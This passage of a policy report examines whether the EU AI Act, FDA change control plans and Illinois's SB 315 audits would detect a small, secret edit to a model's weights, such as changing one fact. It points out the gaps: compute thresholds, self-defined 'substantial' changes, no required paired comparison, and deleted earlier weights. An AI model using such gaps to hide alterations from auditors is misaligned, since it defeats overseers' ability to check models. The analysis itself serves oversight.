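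If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, gives it as a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so an edit to a model with 8 billion weights that processes 10,000 tokens needs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations, about one 70-millionth of the lower threshold.

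The threshold is meant to indicate a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Editing what a model states about one person's employer changes none of these, so a more accurate measure of them than computing power would also exclude the edit.

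The threshold doesn't apply when the original developer makes the edit. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that all later development by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date, and for a model with systemic risk it must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The documentation covers matters such as the training process and the test data, but as the European Commission describes it, it doesn't include a comparison of answers before and after each change.

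The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to a paired audit, but only for medical devices. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer normally has to make a new marketing submission each time it significantly modifies an approved device. If the FDA has reviewed a predetermined change control plan in advance, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new submission for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and their expected impact.

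Whether validation would reveal a small edit depends on the method. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain software that detects strokes on brain scans, provided it still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes. A version that misses a rare type of stroke could pass if it found more of the common ones. The manufacturer would see the problem if the plan instead required running both versions on the same scans and counting, for each type, the strokes that only the old version found. A change outside the plan may need its own submission, depending on how significant it is.

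Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developers it covers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. But the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial,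 so it could reasonably decide that an edit to one fact is not.

The annual audit checks whether the company complies with these requirements, including its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to compare two versions of a model. The audit could still expose a secret edit, because the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. An auditor checking those protections might ask for a log of every change to the weights and compare it with the files. If an unauthorised modification were discovered, the company would have to report it as a critical safety incident only if it had led to death or bodily injury or met one of the law's other criteria.

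The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, which could include earlier weights if the company still has them. The company must keep the full audit report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but the law's section on frameworks and audits doesn't require it to keep earlier versions of the model. If the company has deleted them, a later auditor can't run the paired comparison.
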